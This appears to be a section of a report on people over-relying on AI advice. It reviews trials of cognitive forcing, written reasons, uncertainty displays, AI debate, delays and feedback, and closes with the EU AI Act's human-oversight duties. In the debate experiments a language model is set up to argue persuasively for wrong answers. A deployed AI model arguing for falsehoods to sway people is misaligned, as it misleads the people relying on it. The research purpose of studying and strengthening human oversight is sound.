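Some remedies make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested this "cognitive forcing" in 2021, for example by making people decide first or wait for the AI's answer. It reduced overreliance, but *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. In Yan's more recent experiment, answering first made student teachers less likely to copy misleading advice without reducing the benefit of good advice.

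Asking people for reasons may work even better. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had 129 students draft a data analysis proposal and gave each student eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, four sound and four with a planted flaw, such as an invented reference. The students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and half also had to write a reason for each decision. Those who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others, and accepted at least as many of the sound ones as the others did.

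The reasons were often superficial. Students justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases like "worth adding", and some gave the same reason for rejecting every flawed one. Writing reasons also took time. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median decision time was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 without. In a workplace where people handle hundreds of recommendations a day, the reasons might soon become a formality.

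These remedies do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, especially among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Raees and Papangelis rate cognitive forcing as helpful overall, but 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used novices, so a hospital would need to test the method on its own doctors.

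### Showing uncertainty

Telling people how sure the AI is might help them spot its mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on medical questions that the AI had answered correctly half of the time. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw individual words shaded to show uncertainty. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information. The table compares these results with those of Tao and colleagues.

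| Remedy | Right advice followed, without and with the remedy | Wrong advice followed, without and with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | 81%, 86% | 65%, 41% |
| One uncertainty score for the answer | 83%, 77% | 52%, 55% |
| Uncertainty for each step | 83%, 82% | 52%, 52% |
| Uncertainty for each word | 83%, 89% | 52%, 57% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI about six points more often, whether it was right or wrong. This increased the AI's influence without improving accuracy, which was about 65% with or without the shading. Scores for each step had the side effect of making people search the web less and open the AI's links less often, on 32% of questions compared with 56% without the scores.

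None of the three displays detectably changed accuracy, but with only 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and language models are often overconfident when they estimate their own uncertainty, so better estimates might help people more.

Explanations have a similar weakness. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and accuracy hardly changed. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while citing sources was associated with less overreliance. But the study by Chanda and colleagues suggests that sources can mislead too.

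### Arguing both sides

An AI can also present the case for each answer and leave the choice to the person, but whether this helps depends on how accurate the AI is. Ma, Zhang and colleagues compared this role with others in *Beyond Recommender* (2024), in which 140 people sorted news stories into categories. When the AI was 90% accurate, people did best if it simply recommended an answer. When it was 65% accurate, they tended to do best if it listed evidence for and against each option.

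Carro and colleagues tested a stronger version with claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read the debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single AI that argued for one answer.

This is encouraging, but the comparison favours debate in two ways. The single AI argued for the wrong answer as often as for the right one, so we would expect its effects to cancel out. An ordinary assistant that is usually right might raise accuracy as much as a debate does. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points.

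Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because people scored about the same on those as on the question debated. But the interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better on the related questions, so the test could easily have missed a large loss.

An evaluator should not substitute language models for people when testing this remedy. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

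### Delay, payment and feedback

There is less evidence for delaying advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. If the extra time caused this, a delay would act like the general warning and reduce helpful changes along with harmful ones. But the researchers did not control how long people took, and people may spend longer on cases where they doubt the AI. Randomly assigning the length of the delay would show whether the extra time is the cause.

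Raising the stakes in that experiment did not significantly change how people relied on the AI. In the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues, paying people for accuracy improved their decisions but left most of the AI's effect in place. Because that AI was almost always wrong, the quiz cannot show whether payment would also make people reject good advice.

Telling people the right answers afterwards looks more promising. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people adjusted to an assistant's reliability only when they received this feedback. Many doctors and investors learn the outcome of a decision late or never, but an organisation that already pays experts to review a sample of decisions could show the experts' findings to the people who made those decisions.

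### Testing the remedy

The evaluator should randomly assign some users to the remedy and the rest to the old version over the same period, because a comparison of this month with last month would also pick up any change in the cases or the model. Detecting the improvement in the earlier example, from a gain of one point to a gain of 4.5, would take about 2,300 before-and-after decisions in each group.

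Evaluators should report how many helpful and how many harmful changes the remedy prevented or added. Repeating the test after a few months is also worthwhile, because people may get used to a warning or learn to write reasons without thinking.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

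These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to set out how providers can comply.

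Article 14 sets no limit on how often people may follow wrong advice. It requires that they can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI output, but the trials of warnings and uncertainty displays suggest that awareness alone may change little. A standard could instead require providers to test people with both right and wrong advice and to report helpful and harmful changes in their decisions separately.
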